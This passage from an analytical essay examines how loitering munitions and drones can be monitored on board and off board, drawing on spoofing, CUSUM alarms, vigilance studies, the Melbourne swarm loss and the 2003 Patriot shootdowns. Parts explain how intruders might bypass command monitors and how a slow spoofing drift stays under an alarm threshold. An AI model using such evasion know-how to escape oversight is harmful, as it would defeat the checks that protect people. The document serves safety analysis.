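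Before launch, people still check that the unit holds the right rules, that the range is clear and that the weather is acceptable. The rules need particular care, because a working unit loaded with the wrong boundary will still enforce it. Vandenberg Space Force Base's *Flight Termination System* page offers launch companies a timeline and a template of test cases for validating the data they load. SENER's engineers would let the range safety officer install his or her own termination software, so that the people responsible for public safety would write the rules as well as check them.

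A separate unit can also fail by destroying a healthy rocket. A NASA technical bulletin warns that commercial units for uncrewed rockets lack the usual protections against firing by mistake. NASA therefore requires extra protection on crewed flights, where such an error could kill the astronauts before they can escape.

How much of this applies to weapons depends on the limit the monitor has to enforce. Keeping a munition inside a square is much like keeping a rocket inside a corridor, and a separate unit could probably do it well in peacetime. But a rocket's monitor does not have to judge whether a target is lawful, and an enemy rarely sends false navigation signals to a rocket launched from Florida. Even if the munition's guidance and its termination unit have separate satellite receivers, one false signal may mislead both. The inertial sensors provide some protection, mainly on short flights.

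### When someone has tampered with the platform

Unlike an ordinary fault, an intruder may disable the monitor deliberately. In *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) consider a drone whose monitor checks incoming commands and blocks dangerous ones. This works only if every command passes through the monitor, and an intruder who controls other software on the drone may be able to bypass it.

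In a system built for simulated drones, Amorim and colleagues put the flight controls and the monitor in a separate compartment of the computer. A mathematical proof shows that the underlying software prevents programs in one compartment from interfering with another. An intruder who takes over the communications software therefore still cannot reach the flight controls without passing the monitor. The design assumes that the intruder has not altered the flight-control software, so the protection depends on keeping that compartment free of tampering from manufacture onwards.

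A platform that someone has tampered with may send false reports. Its position, self-test results and alarms all reach the operator through software that the intruder may have changed or used to suppress them. Repeating the self-test adds little because the same software reports the result. Digital signatures help against messages forged elsewhere, but they show only which device sent a message, and a compromised device can sign a false one.

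A monitor moved from the weapon to the ground still needs protection. Amorim and colleagues assume that an intruder may also control the ground station and send the drone properly authenticated commands.

### Which shared causes better design can remove

Designers can do a lot without leaving the platform. The table sets out the main remedies and their limits.

| Shared cause | Remedy on board | What remains |
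|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A second sensor that works on a different principle | Conditions that mislead both sensors |
| Power and processor | A separate battery and chip for the monitor | Extra weight, and damage that reaches both |
| Software | A simpler program by different authors | Cases that both groups of authors find difficult |
| Training data | Fixed rules, or images from another source | Objects missing from both sets of images |
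| Specification | A separate person who writes and checks the limits | Errors that nobody finds before launch, and later changes |
| Intrusion | Proven isolation of the monitor | An intruder who gets inside the isolated part |
| Physical damage | Protected parts, placed well apart | Loss of the whole platform |

Sharing of power, processor and software is the easiest to reduce, since a separate chip running a simple program removes much of it. But the Technology Innovation Institute lists size, weight and power among the main obstacles to run-time assurance on small drones, and a cheap munition may have little room for a second set of equipment.

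Giving the monitor independent sensors is harder. False satellite signals don't affect an inertial sensor, but its own errors build up. If its acceleration reading is off by a constant amount b, the uncorrected error in position after a time t is ½bt². With b at 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, the error is 450 metres after five minutes and about 16 kilometres after half an hour. Good military sensors are more accurate than this illustration assumes. The opening example takes place half an hour into the flight, when such a sensor could not show which side of the boundary the munition was on, although it could have revealed a sudden jump in the reported position. Matching camera images to a stored map would give the munition a position that depends on neither satellites nor accumulated acceleration readings, at least in daylight and over recognisable ground.

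A better on-board monitor helps much less with the other causes. A hit that destroys the airframe also destroys the monitor, and an enemy who captures the munition intact captures the monitor too. If an intruder also controls the isolated part, the operator cannot trust anything on board.

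## How off-board monitoring works, from tracking to intervention

An operator who can't trust what a platform reports has to observe it from somewhere else. Air traffic controllers already work this way. *ATC Safety Nets for Remotely Piloted Aircraft* quotes the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, on two kinds of "safety nets": those in the aircraft, such as equipment that helps it avoid a collision, and those on the ground, such as software that alerts a controller when an aircraft is too low. The agency regards both as a last line of defence, not a replacement for ordinary surveillance.

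An off-board monitor for the loitering munition would consist of several machines and people. Telemetry and outside sensors supply position reports. A computer turns the reports into a track, which is a running estimate of the munition's position and velocity, and compares the track with the plan and the mission limits. If the difference is large enough, the computer raises an alarm. A person or a program then decides what to do, and a command goes back to the munition. Each step adds some delay and some error.

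### Two sources of data

Telemetry can include information that radar cannot measure, such as a munition's battery level, its flight mode and the object it is tracking. But a control station that receives only telemetry reproduces any errors in the platform's data, as the operator's screen did in the opening example. A second operator at the same screen would not help, because they would see the same data.

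The alternative is to check the telemetry against independent observation. *Measurement Testbed for Radar and Emitter Localization of UAV at 3.75 GHz* (2022) calls this "trust-but-verify". Civil drones report their own positions to a traffic system, and a separate network of radio sensors locates them by radar and by their transmissions. The network keeps its clocks within nanoseconds of each other because radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so even a small timing error would distort the measured distance. The testbed's large-scale trial covered 16 square kilometres of a city, compared with 100 for the munition's square.

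Radio location can easily detect a drone that transmits, and the drone's signals reveal a lot about its mission, according to *Distributed Multisensor ISAC* (2025), a paper on using mobile phone networks as sensors. Radar also works on a drone that transmits nothing. This matters for a munition, which may keep radio silence to hide from the enemy and would then be harder for its own side to track too.

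*Fusion of Cellular ISAC and Passive RF Sensing for UAV Detection* (2025) reports a field test that combined the two methods. The radar produced 3,106 measurements and covered the whole flight, but it became less accurate beyond about 800 metres. The radio sensors produced a position in 206 of 216 attempts and did best in the first half of the flight, where the radar performed worst. Large military radars reach much further than 800 metres, but hills and trees block them too.

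### From reports to a track

Individual position reports are noisy, so the monitor smooths them. A common method is the Kalman filter, which the field test also used. It predicts where the drone should be now from its last estimated position and velocity, and then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new measurement:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), where K = P / (P + R)

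In one dimension, P is the square of the typical error in the prediction, and R is the square of the typical error in the measurement. If both typical errors are 20 metres, K is 0.5 and the estimate moves halfway from the prediction to the measurement. If the radar's typical error is 60 metres instead, K is 0.1 and the estimate moves a tenth of the way.

Putting telemetry into the same filter would be a serious mistake for a monitor, even though satellite navigation is usually more accurate than radar, because the merged track would hide any disagreement between the two. Suppose, for illustration, that the filter treats the munition's reported position as accurate to 5 metres and the radar's as accurate to 50. If it simply combines the two reports in the opening example, which are six kilometres apart, the result lies only about 60 metres from the false position.

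Civil aviation avoids this. Many aircraft broadcast their own positions through a system called ADS-B, which an attacker can imitate. Baumeister and colleagues explain that an industry standard requires a second sensor to support ADS-B, and that engineers commonly use this sensor to check the broadcast positions instead of merging the two sets of data.

The monitor also has to know which track belongs to the munition. *Tracking for Launch and Reentry Safety Analysis* (2022), guidance from the FAA, which regulates commercial rocket launches in the United States, describes a similar problem. At long range, a radar that relies only on reflections has difficulty telling a rocket's stages and payload apart when they are close together. A transponder, which answers each radar pulse with one of its own, solves this for rockets. On a munition, however, enemy receivers could also pick up the transponder's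 signal, and the transponder could fail along with the platform.

### When to believe a source

Federal launch sites in the United States require at least two adequate, independent tracking sources from lift-off until the rocket reaches orbit. No single failure on the rocket or on the ground may disable all the sources, and data from one source must not influence another.

The FAA calls a source "verified" when it gives the same answer as another independent source, but that verification can expire. In the agency's example, an operator starts with two sources that agree and then loses one. The other still counts as valid until the rocket goes through a shock, such as the separation of a stage. After that, the operator must treat it as invalid until a new source confirms it. The same reasoning applies to a munition. Agreement between telemetry and radar at launch is weak evidence that the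 telemetry is still accurate half an hour later, after the munition has flown through false navigation signals.

Launch operators also calculate beforehand how long a flight can continue without valid data before they must act to keep a protected area safe. For a munition flying at 40 m/s two kilometres from its boundary, the limit would be less than 50 seconds.

### Comparing the track with the plan

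An outside monitor can compare the munition's observed position with the edge of the permitted area. This is the simplest check and needs no telemetry. The monitor can also check whether the munition is on its planned route, whether its permitted hour has ended and whether its reported position matches its radar position. If the command network has the positions of friendly units, the monitor can detect one that drives into the area after launch, which the munition's own boundary check cannot do.

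Some checks require access to the platform. *UAS Behaviour and Consistency Monitoring System for Countering Cyber Security Threats* (Felix, Economou and Knowles, 2014) describes a monitor that uses machine learning to check whether a military drone's behaviour fits its overall mission. The monitor also checks whether each software module is doing something malicious while appearing to operate normally. An outside observer who knows the mission could attempt the behavioural check, but external sensors such as radar cannot inspect running software.

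The monitor should base its comparison on where the munition will be, because its current position will be out of date by the time a command takes effect. Rocket operators do this with the "instantaneous impact point", the place where the rocket would come down if its thrust stopped now. The FAA says that a delay of less than 250 milliseconds in the tracking data suits most vehicles, and that the total delay, from sending the data to the operator's corrective action, should not exceed five seconds.

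At 40 m/s, the munition covers 200 metres during the five-second delay before it starts to turn, and gets another 282 metres closer to the boundary during the turn. An off-board monitor with that delay would have to act about 480 metres before the boundary, compared with 320 metres for the on-board monitor with its one-second reaction time.

### A rule for raising the alarm

Position errors can look like geofence violations. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020) shows a drone flight that appears to cross its geofence briefly several times, and gives flawed position estimates as a possible reason. Users would soon stop paying attention to a monitor that raised an alarm at every such reading, so it needs a rule that ignores brief apparent crossings and responds to lasting ones.

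One such rule is the cumulative sum, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for quality control in factories. At each time step k, the monitor calculates

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + r(k) − c)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. Here r is the gap between the reported and the observed position, and c is an allowance for ordinary disagreement between them. Gaps larger than c add to the sum, and smaller ones reduce it, but never below zero.

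Suppose false signals pull the munition's reported position away from its real one by 5 metres more each second. The monitor takes one reading a second, with c at 40 metres and h at 100 metres. (This is an illustration that ignores noise.) The sum stays at zero for eight seconds and then grows quickly:

| Time (s) | Gap r (m) | Added to the sum (m) | S (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 45 | 5 | 5 |
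| 10 | 50 | 10 | 15 |
| 11 | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| 12 | 60 | 20 | 50 |
| 13 | 65 | 25 | 75 |
| 14 | 70 | 30 | 105 |

The alarm comes at 14 seconds, when the gap is 70 metres. A single bad reading of 130 metres would not trigger it, because S would rise to 90 and fall back to zero within three seconds of normal readings.

The rule also deals with an attacker who could get past the GPS check on the German research drone by drifting the position slowly, because the cumulative sum limits the total error and not just the speed of the drift. It would catch a drift of 50 m/s after three seconds, when the gap is 150 metres. To avoid an alarm indefinitely, an attacker would have to keep the gap at about 40 metres or less. That is far too little to move the munition out of its square, but it could still matter if the target is next to a house.

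If the monitor compares a current radar position with telemetry that is one second old, a munition flying at 40 m/s will show a gap of 40 metres even when nothing is wrong, which uses up the whole allowance c. Engineers therefore have to match the times of the two reports before they compare the positions. A radar that is less accurate at long range needs a larger c there, which makes the monitor less sensitive where the munition is hardest to observe.

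### What false alarms cost

If a monitor's alarm threshold is low enough to catch real faults, noise will sometimes trigger it too. Suppose a weapon has one fault in 1,000 flight hours, and the monitor detects 95% of faults and raises one false alarm every 100 hours. In 1,000 hours it will raise an average of 0.95 real alarms and 10 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are real. A person supervising 20 of these weapons in flight gets a false alarm about every five hours and a real one about every 53 hours.

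The share of real alarms depends heavily on how common faults are. (All these figures are illustrations.)

| Real faults | Faults detected | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 95% | 1 in 100 hours | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 80% | 1 in 1,000 hours | 44% |
| 1 in 10 hours | 95% | 1 in 100 hours | 90% |

The last row could describe a war in which the enemy often sends false navigation signals. Most alarms from the same monitor would then be real, although most were false in peacetime, and operators who learned in training to dismiss them would usually be wrong to do so.

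A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. In the cumulative-sum example, raising h from 100 to 300 metres moves the alarm from 14 seconds to 19, and the munition flies another 200 metres in those five seconds.

Whether it is acceptable for only 9% of alarms to be correct depends on what happens after an alarm. If every alarm ends the mission and each mission lasts an hour, the army loses about one good mission in a hundred, or between ten and eleven for each faulty one that it stops. This seems reasonable if the faulty munition might have hit a village, but not if it would have fallen in a desert. Switching off a weapon that defends a ship against missiles because of a false alarm could be worse than most of the faults.

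### Deciding, and sending a command

Somebody must have the authority to act on an alarm. The Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018), a set of advisory criteria for American military test ranges, says that each test should have people assigned to monitor its safety limits and that they must have the power to stop the operation if the vehicle exceeds those limits. In a military unit, the radar crew often won't have this power over someone else's munition and will have to persuade its operator to intervene.

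A computer on the ground could make the decision instead. It would keep the benefit of independent sensors and save the seconds that a person needs to react, but it would also act on every false alarm.

Even professionals cannot always react in time. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that destruct commands at launch ranges are often unnecessary because the rocket explodes or breaks up before the officer can react. An operator would usually have more time to stop a straying munition in level flight, but might not if it has started its dive.

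Blowing up a rocket over the sea is usually safe, but blowing up a drone over a town may not be. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Safety System (FSS) for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Operation* (2008) looked for alternatives to "destruct" for drones that fly over populated areas, beyond the reach of local termination equipment. The operator of the munition might order it to return to its loiter circle, fly to a safe area or dive into empty ground. If the munition's position estimate is wrong, it will circle in the wrong place, so the operator could instead order it to fly on a fixed compass heading, which does not depend on satellite navigation.

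After the command is sent, the radar crew should keep watching until the track shows that the munition has turned. A slow or jammed link can stop the command, and a faulty or compromised munition can acknowledge an order without carrying it out.

### Where to put the monitor

The control station is the obvious place to monitor the weapon, because the operator already has the mission plan and the abort command there. Its weakness is that it usually depends on telemetry, which comes from the weapon itself. Adding radar data to the same screen would remove much of this weakness, provided that the software shows the telemetry and radar positions separately.

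Neighbouring vehicles can carry sensors to places that ground radar cannot cover. Test teams already do this in a similar way, using a chase aircraft to follow a drone and report on its behaviour. In a swarm, each drone could measure the distance to its neighbours and compare it with their reported positions. But if false signals shift the reported positions of two drones by the same amount in the same direction, the reported distance between them still matches the measured one, and neither drone detects the error. Drones of the same type also share software, and the Technology Innovation Institute warns that the links between them can become unstable in a hostile environment. The institute adds that the complexity of monitoring grows exponentially with the size of the fleet. The number of pairs that could collide grows more slowly than that, but still steeply, from 190 for 20 drones to 124,750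 for 500.

Command networks combine data from many radars, aircraft and ground units, so they give the best view of the whole area. They may be the only place where someone knows both where the munition is and where friendly forces have moved. But they are busy, and a small drone is only one of many tracks. Unless somebody has entered the munition's mission limits into the network, nobody there can tell that it has broken them.

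Test ranges offer the closest monitoring. The Range Commanders Council tells ranges to consider whether air traffic controllers or a military radar unit can follow the drone and contact its operators in time. It suggests ground observers for low-flying drones. It wants plans for cases where the operator, the controllers or both lose the drone's position. The council also says people on the range should be able to judge the drone's condition independently, using the range's own video and instruments.

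Most of this equipment is absent when the weapon is used in combat. A munition with a clean record from a test range earned it under the supervision of radars, observers and safety staff who could stop the flight, so the record partly reflects the range's safeguards. A buyer who relies on the record should ask which of those safeguards will be present in combat. The council notes that new vehicles with better performance may be more than a range can safeguard, so supervision could be inadequate even during testing.

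### How well people supervise

Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, list six dimensions of human control that a NATO research team developed. A person needs freedom of choice, the ability to change the system's behaviour, enough time, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. Each is a matter of degree. The operator in the opening example has the abort command and half an hour but does not understand the situation, so the other dimensions are of little use.

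Keeping supervisors attentive is also difficult. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why wartime radar operators missed submarines. In an experiment he reported in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial, one step a second, and had to report occasional double steps. They missed about 15% in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. The double steps came every few minutes on average, while the supervisor of 20 vehicles in the calculation above waits about 50 hours for a real fault.

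People pay less attention to automation when it is reliable. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer and manage fuel by hand in a simple flight simulator while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. The volunteers had to step in when the system missed a fault. They noticed about a third of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it switched between high and low. People who only had to monitor the system caught nearly all its failures, which suggests that a supervisor of weapons should have few other duties.

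In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain measured how many vehicles one person can handle. They asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect simulated missiles in flight to new targets, with 8, 12 or 16 missiles at a time. Performance and awareness of the situation dropped significantly at 16. The researchers also suggested that performance suffers once a person is busy more than 70% of the time.

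This is far more vehicles per person than the staffing formula of Murphy and Burke allows, which would require 25 people for 12 vehicles with one payload each. The two are hard to compare, because the missiles in the experiment flew themselves and the Navy personnel mainly had to choose targets. Detecting that a missile is not at its reported position is a different job, so the experiment gives some idea of how many vehicles a person can direct but probably overstates how many a person can check.

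False alarms can also come in bursts. An average of one every five hours takes up a tiny part of a supervisor's day, but a single cause, such as jamming or bad weather, can set off alarms on every vehicle at once.

Witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough, because AI targeting reduces the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Boardman and McNeish accept that real-time supervision is sometimes infeasible, for example when a defensive weapon must respond too fast or when there are too many systems to watch. People then have to exercise control beforehand, by limiting where and when the system may act.

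### The Melbourne drone display

The loss of the Melbourne light-show drones shows that outside supervision can fail even when the data arrive. The Technology Innovation Institute attributed the loss to a technical glitch, but *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), the final report by the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, attributes it to wind. The report also gives a higher number of losses than the Institute, with 427 of the 500 drones ending up in Victoria Harbour.

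The drones flew a programmed route by themselves. A pilot supervised them from a laptop that received their telemetry over Wi-Fi, and a copilot watched the swarm and the airspace. The drones could cope with wind of up to 8 m/s. The crew's last reading was 7 m/s, but they took it at ground level, 13 minutes before take-off. The company's wind plan allowed the crew to send up a single drone to test the wind at show height, but the pilot did not know about this option.

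The pilot gave the launch command at 18:30:15, and the drones took off after a ten-second countdown. The main events followed within two and a half minutes:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 18:30:35 | The laptop shows wind of 9.9 m/s, above the limit |
| About 18:30:40 | The laptop shows 45 drones with position errors |
| 18:31:11 | The swarm starts moving towards the show area, as programmed |
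| 18:31:43 | The pilot orders the swarm to hold position but has not selected any drones |
| 18:31:48 | A second order reaches every connected drone |
| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The laptop loses contact with almost 400 drones |

The wind reached 18.5 m/s, more than twice the limit. Drones collided, and at least 11 crossed the geofence. The drones received the order to hold position, but their motors were too weak to do so, and most sank slowly into the harbour. A rule against landing on water would probably not have saved them.

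The laptop displayed the wind speed in a corner of the screen throughout the flight, but neither crew member knew it was there, because the feature had come with a software update for which the company gave no formal training. The display also had no alarm. The pilot later said that they would probably have stopped the show if they had noticed the reading. The ATSB did not count the missing alarm as a cause, since it could not determine whether an alarm would have helped a crew who did not know about the display understand what was wrong.

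The alarms that did appear were about individual drones. If a drone was more than 0.8 metres from its planned position, the system showed an error classed as information only, and pilots were to intervene only if the distance kept growing. At the worst moment, 397 drones had this error at once, which meant that something was affecting the whole swarm. The software had no alarm for that, and the crew did not connect the errors to the wind.

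The copilot's direct view did not help either. The copilot saw that drones were out of position but did not link this to the wind. The pilot had spent 18 of the last 30 minutes before launch moving the show to avoid a boat's mast, which takes about five minutes for someone familiar with the job. The pilot had also taken over some of the copilot's duties because the copilot was out of practice. The client and the company's new chief executive were waiting for the show to start.

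Even a crew that recognised the problem would have had few good commands to give. The drones could not detect obstacles, so ordering all of them home at once would probably have caused collisions. The best time to intervene was before the swarm moved out over the water, which happened about half a minute after the first excessive wind reading.

Investigators later ruled out false navigation signals by checking the positions on the laptop against footage from security cameras around the harbour, which matched. In a live operation, this comparison would have to happen within seconds. In Melbourne, just over a minute passed between the first position errors and the first order that got through. The loitering munition would fly about 2.7 kilometres in that time.

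The company now requires two approved pilots at every show and flies a test drone beforehand to measure the wind. It has added points in the launch sequence where the crew must decide whether to continue, and it limits interruptions before launch. The ATSB recommended that the manufacturer add an alarm for excessive wind. The manufacturer had said this was technically possible but had not committed to it by the time the report came out.

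## What off-board monitoring can detect that on-board checks cannot

In Melbourne, the drones measured the wind themselves, but the crew overlooked the reading. An outside monitor adds more when it has data the platform could not have collected. It has this advantage in five kinds of failure, several of which contributed to American Patriot air-defence missiles shooting down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

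### A false position

The simplest case is the opening example, in which the munition's reported position is six kilometres from the radar track. To detect the error, the observer needs an independent track and the boundary of the square.

A second radar on another hill could usually settle which report is right, but the crew may not have time to check it. Ignoring a munition that has strayed could kill people, while recalling one that was inside the square wastes one mission, so it is reasonable to order the munition back before anyone knows which report is right.

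The outside sensor also has to be accurate enough for the limit in question. A radar with a typical error of 50 metres can easily show that the munition is four kilometres outside its area. It can't show whether the munition is heading for a radar truck or for a house 30 metres away. (These figures are an illustration.)

### A target that other sensors contradict

The munition's targeting software compares a camera image with stored examples and reports a radar truck. A wrong match can score as highly as a right one, so the score alone does not reveal the mistake. An outside observer may have video from a reconnaissance drone that shows a row of passenger windows on the vehicle, or a radio receiver that picks up no radar signal from that spot.

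Suppose the software matches 95% of radar trucks and, wrongly, 5% of other large vehicles, and that the square contains 20 other large vehicles for every radar truck. For every 0.95 correct matches there is then one wrong match (20 × 0.05), so only 49% of matched vehicles are radar trucks. Now add a receiver that picks up a signal from 90% of radar trucks and wrongly attributes one to 2% of other vehicles. The odds that a matched vehicle is a radar truck become

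- (0.95 × 0.90) / (1 × 0.02) ≈ 43 to 1 if the receiver picks up a signal
- (0.95 × 0.10) / (1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.1 to 1 if it does not

If the receiver detects a radar signal, the chance that the target is a radar truck rises from 49% to 98%. If it detects none, the chance falls to 9%. (All figures here are illustrative.) The receiver helps this much because its errors are independent of the camera's. An enemy can weaken the test by switching radars off. If the receiver detects only half of the radar trucks, the absence of a signal lowers the chance only to about 33%.

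The observer also has to know which vehicle the munition has selected. Usually only the munition can transmit that information, so this check needs telemetry as well as independent observation.

Adding a person doesn't guarantee a better identification. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the American think tank CNAS, cites an analysis of the war in Afghanistan that attributes about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces to mistaken identification. Human operators made most of those mistakes.

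### Circumstances that change after launch

A weapon can also attack wrongly when all its onboard systems work. Twenty minutes after launch, a bus full of refugees may stop beside the targeted radar truck, the truck's crew may surrender, or headquarters may agree to a ceasefire. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on people who have surrendered, but their truck looks the same on the munition's camera as before. A ceasefire may leave no visible trace near the target.

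The observer needs a live view of the target's surroundings, reports from troops nearby and the latest orders. The view must be wide enough to include people who could reach the danger area before the munition strikes. If the warhead is dangerous within a radius r, and vehicles can approach at a speed v, the observer must watch out to a distance of

R = r + vt

where t is the time between the last look at the area and the explosion. With a danger radius of 50 metres and cars travelling at 15 m/s, a picture that is ten seconds old at impact has to cover a radius of 200 metres. A picture that is a minute old has to cover 950 metres, which is more than 20 times the area. (Again, the numbers are an illustration.)

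The US military faced this problem with the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), which it developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. LOCAAS could search 62 square miles and destroy any object that matched its library of targets. CNAS reports that the weapon passed its tests but never entered service, because defence leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially over larger areas or longer missions. A data link to an operator could have solved the problem, but it would have raised the cost and given an enemy something new to attack.

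### Vehicles that each obey their own limits

Suppose a commander sends ten munitions into the square with permission to attack one radar truck each, and all ten select the same truck. Each munition has stayed within its limits, but ten explosions may destroy a house that would have survived one. To prevent this, an observer must know which target each munition has selected.

Two systems can also provoke each other. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes how, in March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt. A pilot with no other information can reasonably take a radar lock as a sign of an enemy. Someone with a map of both friendly positions could have warned the pilot if they had noticed the lock in time.

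Patriot radars could also interfere with one another. Ding explains that when several operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" that looked like the paths of ballistic missiles. Each battery's software then processed a false track as if it were real. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot unit, described operators seeing "spurious targets". To recognise a ghost track, an observer would need the tracks from all the radars involved and data from a different kind of sensor, which should show an aircraft and no missile.

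### Missing reports

A platform that should report every second may stop reporting without triggering any on-board warning. Its transmitter can lose power, or its antenna can break, while its software runs normally. An outside observer can detect the gap only if someone has specified when reports should arrive. The observer also needs an independent track of the munition's position to tell whether it has stopped transmitting or crashed.

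A single missing report means little. If each report has a 10% chance of getting lost, and losses are independent, an alarm after three missing reports in a row would sound falsely about three times an hour. An alarm after five would do so about once in 31 hours. (This is an illustration. Real losses come in bursts, for example when a hill blocks the signal.)

Equipment that transmits only when another system calls it can stay broken much longer, because nobody notices the failure until a call goes unanswered.

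### The loss of the Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornado bombers were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait. The second, ZG710, had just begun its descent and was at almost 18,000 feet when a US Patriot missile destroyed it and killed both crew. The fullest public official account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry. In this case, the platform is the Patriot battery, and the outside observers are its headquarters and the rest of the air-defence network.

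The battery's system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it coming directly at the battery. The programmed criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending bomber. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The classification also depended on IFF (identification friend or foe), in which a transponder on the aircraft automatically answers a radio query. The battery used the encrypted version, Mode 4, and received no answer. It could not use the unencrypted Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft had, because nobody had loaded the codes. The crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that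 US Central Command concluded they fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

The wider network had information that could have raised doubts. Planners had arranged the mission, and the Tornado was following the published speeds and heights for a return to the base. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which had the voice and data links they lacked. The board believed this isolation might also have made it harder to obtain the Mode 1 codes. Its published summary does not establish whether anyone else had identified this track as a Tornado before the launch.

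The Tornado's crew did not know that their transponder was silent. Ground staff had tested Mode 4 successfully before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches at the proper times during the flight. The board concluded that the transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that might not have shown in the cockpit. The RAF had procedures for returning with a broken transponder, but a crew could use them only if they knew about the fault.

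A British missile unit also provided an outside check by regularly testing the IFF of departing aircraft. It neither reported ZG710 nor logged a fault, yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any IFF signal during the mission. The lack of a fault report could mean that the transponder had passed the test or that nobody had tested it.

The RAF board made 12 recommendations, including research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer coordination between those who planned the use of airspace and those who ran operations. According to the Ministry of Defence summary, the head of RAF Strike Command also wanted every aircraft to complete a "positive challenge and response" check with a control authority after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. Only an answer counts as a pass in the check, so nobody can mistake a forgotten test for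 a successful one. The cockpit warning is faster and covers the whole flight, but the check with the control authority also tests parts that the warning may not cover, such as the antenna.

### The loss of the F/A-18

On 2 April 2003, two US Navy F/A-18s were returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk when a Patriot battery near Karbala mistook one for an Iraqi missile. According to US Central Command's findings, summarised in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the battery notified a command centre, which also designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery detected the jet and made the same mistake. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The command centre ordered a launch, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

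In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, gives a different account of the order. After the Tornado loss, Hawley explains, the batteries kept their launchers on standby, apparently because commanders wanted a second look before the system fired. On 2 April, the officer directing the engagement ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare for a launch. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so making a launcher ready allowed it to fire at once. Hawley adds that investigators later attributed the false missile track to interference between electronic signals, which fits Ding's description of ghost tracks.

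A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. It also found that Patriot, the Air Force's AWACS radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships lacked the links to share data properly and could not match each other's tracks. A Patriot battery could therefore be "very much alone". The Navy presumably knew that two of its jets were returning to the Kitty Hawk, but there was no dependable way to show this on a Patriot screen.

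The task force recommended repairing Mode 4, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft and sharing a better picture of the airspace. It also wanted operators to have more control over Patriot's main actions, supported by new software, displays and training.

### Whether better information would have saved the aircraft

Better outside information would probably have saved the Tornado. The RAF board thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have improved the Patriot crew's chances of recognising a friendly aircraft without a working IFF. But someone would have had to match the track with the flight plan and contact the crew within a minute. The check after take-off looks more reliable because, if the fault was already present, it could have revealed the transponder failure long before the aircraft came near the battery.

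Other remedies are less certain. Loading the Mode 1 codes would have helped only if the transponder could still reply in that mode, and a complete power failure would have prevented any reply. The board thought even a delay might have been enough, because the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the target had been a real missile, the crew could have been killed while waiting to fire.

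Some useful outside information did not need a live link. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Commanders could not have known the final count in March 2003, but they knew that a great many of their own aircraft were in the air. Narrower criteria or a requirement for stronger evidence could have built that knowledge into the batteries beforehand.

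The case for outside information is weaker for the F/A-18, because two batteries and a command centre were already exchanging reports. The second battery used the same type of radar and software as the first, so its agreement was much weaker evidence than the operators supposed. If the track was a ghost, another Patriot radar may even have helped to cause it. In the beta-factor model described earlier, β would then be close to 1, and a third Patriot battery would have added false confidence. A report from AWACS or the Navy could have contradicted the batteries, and it could have helped even in the short time after the launch, because operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight.

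It is also unclear how much the command centre could have worked out for itself in the F/A-18 case. According to Hawley, an Army board thought there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch and recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley considers this hindsight. The Washington Post reported that Central Command found no reason for disciplinary action.

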